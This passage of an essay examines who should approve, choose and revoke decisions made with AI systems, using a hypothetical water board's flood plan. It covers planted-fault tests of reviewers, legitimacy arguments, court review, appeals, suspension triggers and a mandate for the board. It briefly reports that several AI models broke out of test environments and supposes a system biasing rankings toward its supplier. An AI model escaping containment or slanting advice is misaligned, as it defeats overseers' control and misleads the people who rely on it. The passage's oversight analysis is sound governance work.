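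An approver also needs the power to refuse. That power is weaker when she fears losing her position or when the fallback is bad, as it is for voters facing a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. Tomašev and colleagues cite research from aviation and medicine on how a large gap in rank or expertise can stop people from raising concerns. A chair may feel that gap strongly when the system has usually been right and the engineers trust it. The board could agree beforehand to let her send a plan back once without giving a technical reason.

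Reviewers can refuse more easily when nothing proceeds without their approval. After several of its models broke out of test environments, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that some high-risk training environments would remain paused until people had reviewed them. A late review then delays the company's work, which is safer than leaving code in use while it waits for review.

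None of this shows whether the approver catches errors, and neither does her refusal rate. The approver who lowered accuracy from 90% to 88.5% overturned 75 picks in 1,000. An approver who corrected three-quarters of the machine's errors and overturned none of its correct picks would also overturn 75, but would raise accuracy to 97.5%.

Planted faults can be used to test whether an approver catches errors. Pistillo and colleagues point out that American airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray screens, and that clinical laboratories must test samples whose results the examiners already know. They propose that AI companies hide faulty code in agents' work, and flawed proposals among the decisions reserved for people, to see whether anyone catches them. The water board could include a plan that counts one pumping station twice or puts the new village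 below the flood level. It would have to tell the chair that the plan was a test as soon as she had decided, and make sure that nobody carried it out.

The approver must not know which plans are planted, and even suspecting a test will make her more careful than usual. The board should include sound plans too, because an approver who refuses everything would catch every fault. It needs to measure both *c*, the share of faulty plans she catches, and *f*, the share of sound plans she refuses, and small tests estimate both imprecisely. If she catches 6 of 20 planted faults, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. To estimate an *f* of around 5% to within two percentage points, the board would need about 450 sound plans. A single board will never have that many, but fifty boards could pool their results, or the engineers could run the test on routine decisions such as pump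 replacements.

People can plant only the faults they think of, so planted faults don't test for the unforeseen ones that are the real concern in an opaque model. One partial remedy is to put an error in the model itself, for instance by halving the river's peak flow, and let it produce plans as usual. The drawings and prices would look normal, but the forecasts of flood damage would be far too low. If neither the engineers nor the chair noticed, the board would know that their approval is no check on the modelling, and that it needs a separately built flood model before anyone signs.

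## Who should hold the choice, and how it can be taken back

A second flood model would help the water board judge its plans, but the board would still have to decide who has the right to choose one and who can stop the work if the choice turns out badly. If the board names nobody, the choice falls to the company that supplies the AI system, because it controls the ranking.

### Five possible choosers

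The table compares five candidates for making the choice. Accountability here means the people affected can make the chooser answer for the decision, and consent means they agreed to be bound by the chooser's decision. Capture means someone with a private interest has gained control of a public decision.

| Chooser | Competence | Accountability | Consent | Speed | Exposure to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
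| Official | Depends on her advisers | Clear, if the people affected can remove her | Indirect | Days | One person to lobby or threaten |
| Expert panel | High on facts, ordinary on values | Weak unless it publishes its reasons | Indirect | Months | Shared employers and funders |
| Affected public | Good local knowledge, little modelling | Nobody to dismiss | Strongest | Months | Organised groups, and whoever runs the process |
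| AI system within limits | Possibly the highest, where people have tested it | Falls on whoever set the limits | Only to the limits | Seconds | Whoever supplies, updates or instructs it |
| Owner of the system | Knows the system but not the valley | To shareholders | None | Days | Already has a private interest |

Accountability does little to protect the people affected by an official's decisions if only someone else can remove her. In April 2014 Flint, Michigan, began taking its drinking water from the local river to save money. The governor had put the city under an emergency manager, whose powers overrode those of the elected council. Nobody treated the water to stop it corroding the pipes, and lead leached into it. In March 2015 the council voted 7 to 1 to go back to Detroit's water, but the emergency manager at the time refused. He answered to the governor, and residents could not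 dismiss him. The city did not switch back until October.

A government can let experts make a choice while keeping control of the aim, as the UK does with the Bank of England. The Bank's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee has set interest rates since 1997, but the government sets the inflation target, now 2%. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to write to the finance minister to explain why. This works partly because a new inflation figure comes out every month, while a panel that chose a flood plan might wait decades for a comparable figure. A panel may also keep its evidence to itself, as the Yang–Mills committee did at first.

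The affected public has the best claim to consent, but a whole valley cannot easily hold a discussion. AI systems may help. The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, collects people's opinions and drafts statements that the group might endorse. It predicts how each person would rank the drafts, picks a winner by a simulated vote, and revises it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time. They still had to write every opinion and criticism themselves.

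*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on a method that takes less of people's time. In the experiment, 746 Americans divided a budget among four AI safety priorities in three ways. In one, the participant argued with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then argued on her behalf. In the third, a single AI system interviewed her and wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for arguing in person, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system. People rated the first two about equally fair.

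According to the paper's summary, agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single system and arguing in person. That figure comes from one questionnaire, and on the ratings out of 10 they closed only about half the gap. The other participants in every discussion were also simulated, so the experiment did not test a group of real people with conflicting interests, and nobody faced a loss as serious as losing a village.

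In 5,947 discussions from a separate test with simulated people, an agent pulled the budget further towards its own person's wishes if that person had told it to write more or cooperate less. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence. The more serious problem is that a landowner who knew how to instruct an agent, or could afford a better one, would have more say than his neighbours. The organisers could give everyone the same model and word limit, but some people would still write better instructions. For now, the water board could use such agents to collect objections from people who cannot attend meetings, but should not let the agents' discussion settle the plan.

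Albania has given the title of minister to Diella, an AI system that began as a chatbot in January 2025. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as the cabinet member who would oversee all public procurement, and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). A presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella.

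Diella does not appear to have decided any tenders. Nearly a year later, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that Diella would "eventually" help to monitor purchases and evaluate tenders, and that the government had not fully explained how. Rama has since presented a new procurement system in which technology supports every step but people make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella would assemble a file on each bidder from more than 40 public registers and supervise the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, a second AI system, Gjoni, is to join it. Rama says anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand, the same article reports.

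A machine that scores bids may remove one opportunity for bribery, but people can still bribe those who write the specifications, maintain the registers and install the updates. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported measures against eight people, including the agency's director. As of August 2026 prosecutors had not indicted anyone, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, according to IntelliNews.

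If nobody plans who will make a choice, it can fall to the system's owner. In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to switch on its Starlink satellite internet near Crimea so that sea drones could attack Russian warships. Elon Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made his company complicit in a major act of war. Whether or not he was right, he had the decision because his company controlled the network, though no government had given it to him. The water board's supplier would be in a similar position if it alone could run the flood model or change the ranking.

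The board can divide the work among these candidates. Elected members should choose the plan, since that is a reserved decision and voters can remove them. Experts can decide which plans are safe enough to consider. The AI system can operate the gates during a storm under rules that members have set. The supplier should not make any of these decisions.

### Danaher's argument about algocracy

Even if elected members choose, the villagers may ask why they should accept a decision based on a model whose reasoning nobody can follow. This is a question about *legitimacy*, the quality that makes a decision binding on people who disagree with it.

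In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part. This can happen even if people still sign every decision. He argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy, because people must be able to participate in and understand a legitimate procedure, and this reliance limits both. He thinks better outcomes do not remove the threat, because a procedure should also be judged by how it treats people. He models the argument on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by the wise. Estlund thinks that even if some people know best which laws would work, they need to justify those laws with reasons that everyone else can understand.

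Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space. The workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher thinks that knowing the general purpose is not enough when a government coerces people. If a system selects people for tax audits, citizens should be able to scrutinise the factors it uses, though they need not follow every detail.

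He does not conclude that governments should get rid of such systems. That would mean giving up better tax collection, more efficient power grids, and perhaps some fairness, since a carefully built system could avoid some of the prejudices of the officials it replaces.

The argument depends on who has to understand the procedure. If every citizen must understand it, very few current decisions are legitimate, because hardly anyone can follow, for example, a central bank's forecasts. If it is enough that independent people can examine a decision and challenge it on everyone else's behalf, the central bank meets the requirement, but the flood model does not, at least until someone outside the supplier can test it. This weaker requirement seems right, and the board can meet it.

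*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* objects that opacity makes a decision illegitimate only when it leads to a breach of people's rights or of the government's duties to them. This happened when subpostmasters could not answer charges based on Horizon's figures. The paper doubts that algorithms have such duties in the relevant sense. But the board has duties to the villagers whatever tools it uses, so it cannot escape them by blaming the system.

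### Justifying a decision without explaining it

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) reply that people need a good justification for a decision rather than an explanation of how the machine reached it. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. A man who gives blood only to get a free test for a disease has a motivating reason but not a good normative one, because his donation could put patients at risk and he could see his doctor instead.

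They are sceptical of software that is supposed to explain an opaque model. It often fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one case, much as a straight line can touch a curve at one point. The formula may be right for one loan applicant and wrong for the next. Understanding a decision also doesn't guarantee that it is fair. An otherwise sensible algorithm that gave drivers of red sports cars a lower chance of a kidney would be easy to understand but still unacceptable.

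Their main example is Tom, a patient whom an algorithm has placed 57th of 100 in the queue for a kidney. The first 50 patients are all white, in their fifties and in poor health. The other 50, including Tom, are Black, in their twenties and in good health. To justify Tom's place, the hospital would have to compare patients' needs, their chances of surviving surgery and the years of life each might gain. Babic and colleagues think this queue would be hard to justify, however the algorithm produced it.

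The reply works well for a bad decision like this one, but it is weaker when several decisions could be justified. Suppose members could justify ten of the 100 flood plans, and the system favours the one that uses its supplier's gates. The members could give good reasons for that plan and never notice the favouritism. A hospital could look for a similar bias across thousands of patients, but the board is choosing only once, so it would have to look for the bias directly, for example by hiding the makers' names and seeing whether the ranking changes.

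A second reply is that people can accept a procedure without being able to inspect it. Ferreira defends this in *Inscrutable processes* by pointing to the results. A child who avoids a hot stove because her parents told her to is as safe as one who understands burns, and people who rely on each other's thinking can achieve more than they could alone. This is close to Raz's view of authority. Ferreira assumes that the procedure works and has a worthwhile aim, and accepts that people who do not know why guidance works are bad at applying it to new cases. The argument gives the villagers a reason to follow a procedure that serves them, but it does not establish that the board has a right to impose one.

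Consent might give the board that right. Patients agree to operations they cannot evaluate, and residents could vote to let the system operate the gates. For the vote to count as consent, residents would need to know what the system may decide and have a tolerable alternative. They should also share the risk, since people can reasonably accept a rule when any district might be the one that floods. But the villagers already know that some plans would demolish their homes. Because the town can outvote them, its agreement does not establish their consent, and the board owes them more than a vote.

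### How courts review experts

Legislatures have long given decisions to people who know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, proposes borrowing from American administrative law, which controls the expert agencies that Congress creates. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when delegating a very important question. The agency must publish its plans and consider public comments. Courts then check that the agency looked at the evidence and gave reasons.

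Two cases show how judges can review an agency's decision without repeating the experts' analysis. In 1981 the American road safety agency cancelled a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, because it thought people would disconnect the belts. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily, partly because it had not considered requiring airbags alone. The judges did not have to work out how many lives airbags save. In *Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), an appeals court refused to enforce a rule on heating smoked fish because the food regulator had not disclosed the scientific data it relied on and had not answered the objection that so much heat would make whitefish impossible to sell.

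A reviewer with no training in hydraulics could ask similar questions about the flood plan. Did the board consider using the farmland without moving the village? Did it answer the farmers who said their fields drain slowly? This review might well find a missing option, but it would not catch a wrong storm forecast if the paperwork was in order.

Caputo writes about the governance of AI itself. For example, an AI system might propose the level of risk at which a company must test a model more thoroughly, and an accountable person would accept or reject it. He calls the analysis preliminary and says administrative law does not fit some of the problems. One difficulty is that its procedures work partly because they take a lot of work to fake. An agency that has to answer 5,000 comments must assign people to read them, and some of those people may change their minds. An AI system could write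 5,000 answers in minutes without changing the plan.

But an AI system also has an advantage, because people can run it again. The engineers could delete the farmers' comment, rerun the system, and check whether the plan changes. If it doesn't, the comment made no difference to the plan, even if it received a long reply.

They could test the system's stated reasons in the same way. American courts judge an agency on the reasons it gave at the time and do not usually search for hidden motives, but in 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the government's stated reason, enforcing voting rights, seemed "contrived". Caputo wants AI systems to give their true reasons too, and hopes that methods for examining their internal workings will give people more assurance than they have with officials. Babic and colleagues would be content with good reasons. The system's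 account matters more when it operates the gates than when members choose the plan and have to give the reasons themselves. If the system logs that it flooded the eastern fields because a western pump had failed, the engineers can replay the storm with the pump working. If the system floods the same fields again, the pump failure was not the reason, or not the only one.

### What the people affected are owed

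European courts have begun to say what an explanation should contain. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

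This requires more than Babic and colleagues' justification, because it concerns the principles that the company actually used. But people can find out how different data would change a model's result without following its reasoning. Suppose the highest-ranked flood plan demolishes the village. The engineers can raise the value that the system places on each village home until a different plan comes first. If raising it by a fifth is enough, the villagers have a strong argument that this value decided the ranking and that the board should reconsider it. If the engineers have to multiply it by ten, the villagers would do better to challenge something else, such as the storm forecast.

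The ruling is about personal data, so it probably does not cover a plan for a whole valley. The Aarhus Convention of 1998 is more relevant. It gives people in most European countries the right to obtain environmental information, take part in many environmental decisions, and challenge those decisions in court. These rights are of limited use to people who cannot pay an engineer to read the information. The board should therefore pay for an expert whom the villagers choose.

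### Taking the choice back

An appeal can correct one decision without changing the system that made it. From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income, as if they had earned the same amount every fortnight. In 2017 a tribunal began ruling that this did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal those rulings, but kept using the method for everyone else until 2019. It later agreed to refund A$721 million for 470,000 debts. A successful appeal should therefore require an organisation to re-examine every decision with the same fault. People who appeal also need protection. IntelliNews reports that Albanian prosecutors suspect a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped to make him withdraw appeals against an agency's tenders.

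An expiry date makes supporters of an arrangement defend it again, instead of leaving its critics to get it repealed. But renewal can become routine. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set sixteen surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent. Renewal is most likely to be automatic when letting the power lapse would be a disaster, so the board needs to have another way to operate its gates ready before the expiry date.

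Some failures must be dealt with before an appeal can be heard or the system's authority expires. For these, the board needs a trigger, an event that suspends that authority without a vote. The trigger has to balance false alarms against missed failures. Suppose that before each high water the flood model gives a range that should contain the peak level 90% of the time. One miss is weak evidence against the model. If the board suspends the system after three misses in ten high waters, and the misses are independent, a sound model has a 7% chance of being suspended, and a model that misses 40% of the time has an 83% chance. If the board waited for five misses, the sound model would almost never be suspended, but the bad one would have more than a 60% chance of staying in use.

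Suspension is useful only if something else can take over. In December 2015 hackers seized control of the systems at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within hours because staff could still go to the substations and work the switches by hand. The water board would need gates that people can move without the software, and a crew that practises moving them, since people lose skills they do not use.

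Much of the flood scheme cannot be undone. Flint went back to Detroit's water, but that could not undo the lead its children had already drunk. Building in stages limits how much the board commits before it learns more. Suppose the whole scheme costs €200 million if built at once, or €80 million for a first stage and €140 million for a second. Building in stages costs €20 million more if the board finishes the scheme, but saves €120 million if it stops after the first stage. On cost alone, it is worthwhile if the chance of stopping is above one in seven. The board also has to weigh the extra years the town would spend behind incomplete defences.

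### A mandate for the water board

The board could adopt the following mandate before it looks at any ranking.

1. By public vote, the members adopt the aims of the scheme and the weight they give to homes, farmland, old buildings and cost. Only they can change these, and any change means ranking the plans again.
2. The members choose the plan by majority vote. A plan that demolishes homes needs two-thirds.
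3. The AI system may generate plans, forecast damage and criticise plans. It must also supply the best plan of each kind that it discarded, with the assumption that counted most against it.
4. Three engineers with no ties to the supplier decide which plans are safe enough for the menu, and publish their reasons. The menu has five to ten plans, including repair of the old dykes and, if they are safe enough, a plan that keeps the village, one without movable gates and one drawn up by people.
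5. Before the vote, a separate team forecasts the damage from each plan with its own model. The board also publishes the plans and answers objections.
6. If no plan is better than repair once the engineers have corrected the scores for error, or the members cannot agree within six months, the board repairs the weakest dykes and looks for new plans within five years.
7. The members publish their reasons for the choice and their answer to the strongest objection. That the system ranked a plan first does not count as a reason.
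8. The chair signs only if the board has followed clauses 1 to 7. She may send a plan back once without giving a technical reason.
9. During a storm the system operates the gates under rules that the members have set, with farmland flooding before houses. The duty engineer may take over at any time. If the rules do not cover a situation, the gates stay where they are until she answers.
10. Everyone whose home or land is at risk receives notice, the assumptions behind the forecast, and the changes in those assumptions that would have produced a different plan. The board pays for an expert of their choice.
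11. They may appeal within three months to a panel that a court appoints. The panel can see the supplier's secrets, stop demolition while it decides, and send the plan back, but it cannot choose another one. If an appeal succeeds, the board re-examines every decision with the same fault.
12. The system loses control of the gates after three forecast misses in ten high waters, after any software change that the engineers have not tested, or if the supplier refuses access. Only a vote of the members can restore it.
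13. The system's authority over the gates expires after five years unless the members renew it following a public review. Each new stage of building needs its own vote.
14. The board keeps a copy of the model and data that it can run without the supplier, and a crew that practises working the gates by hand twice a year.
15. The supplier may not build any part of the scheme or earn more if the board picks a particular plan.
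16. Changing the mandate takes a two-thirds vote and three months' notice, and does not affect appeals that have already begun.

The two-thirds rule in clause 2 is the easiest to dispute. On a board of fifteen, six members could protect a few dozen homes in the village by blocking a plan that would save hundreds in the town. The rule is defensible because the villagers cannot outvote the town, so a simple majority would make the village much easier to sacrifice. Clause 6 also keeps a deadlock from leaving the dykes unrepaired. If repair would leave the town in serious danger, the members should lower the threshold before they know which plan would benefit.

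Suppose the members choose a plan that floods farmland in its first stage and moves the village in its second. In the third winter after the first stage opens, the river rises above the forecast range for the third time in seven high waters. Under clause 12, the crew takes control of the gates from the system that day and works them by hand. The members ask the separate team why the forecasts were too low, and it finds that the model underestimates how fast water runs off the hills. The second stage needs a new vote under clause 13, so the villagers are still in their homes when the board ranks the plans again.
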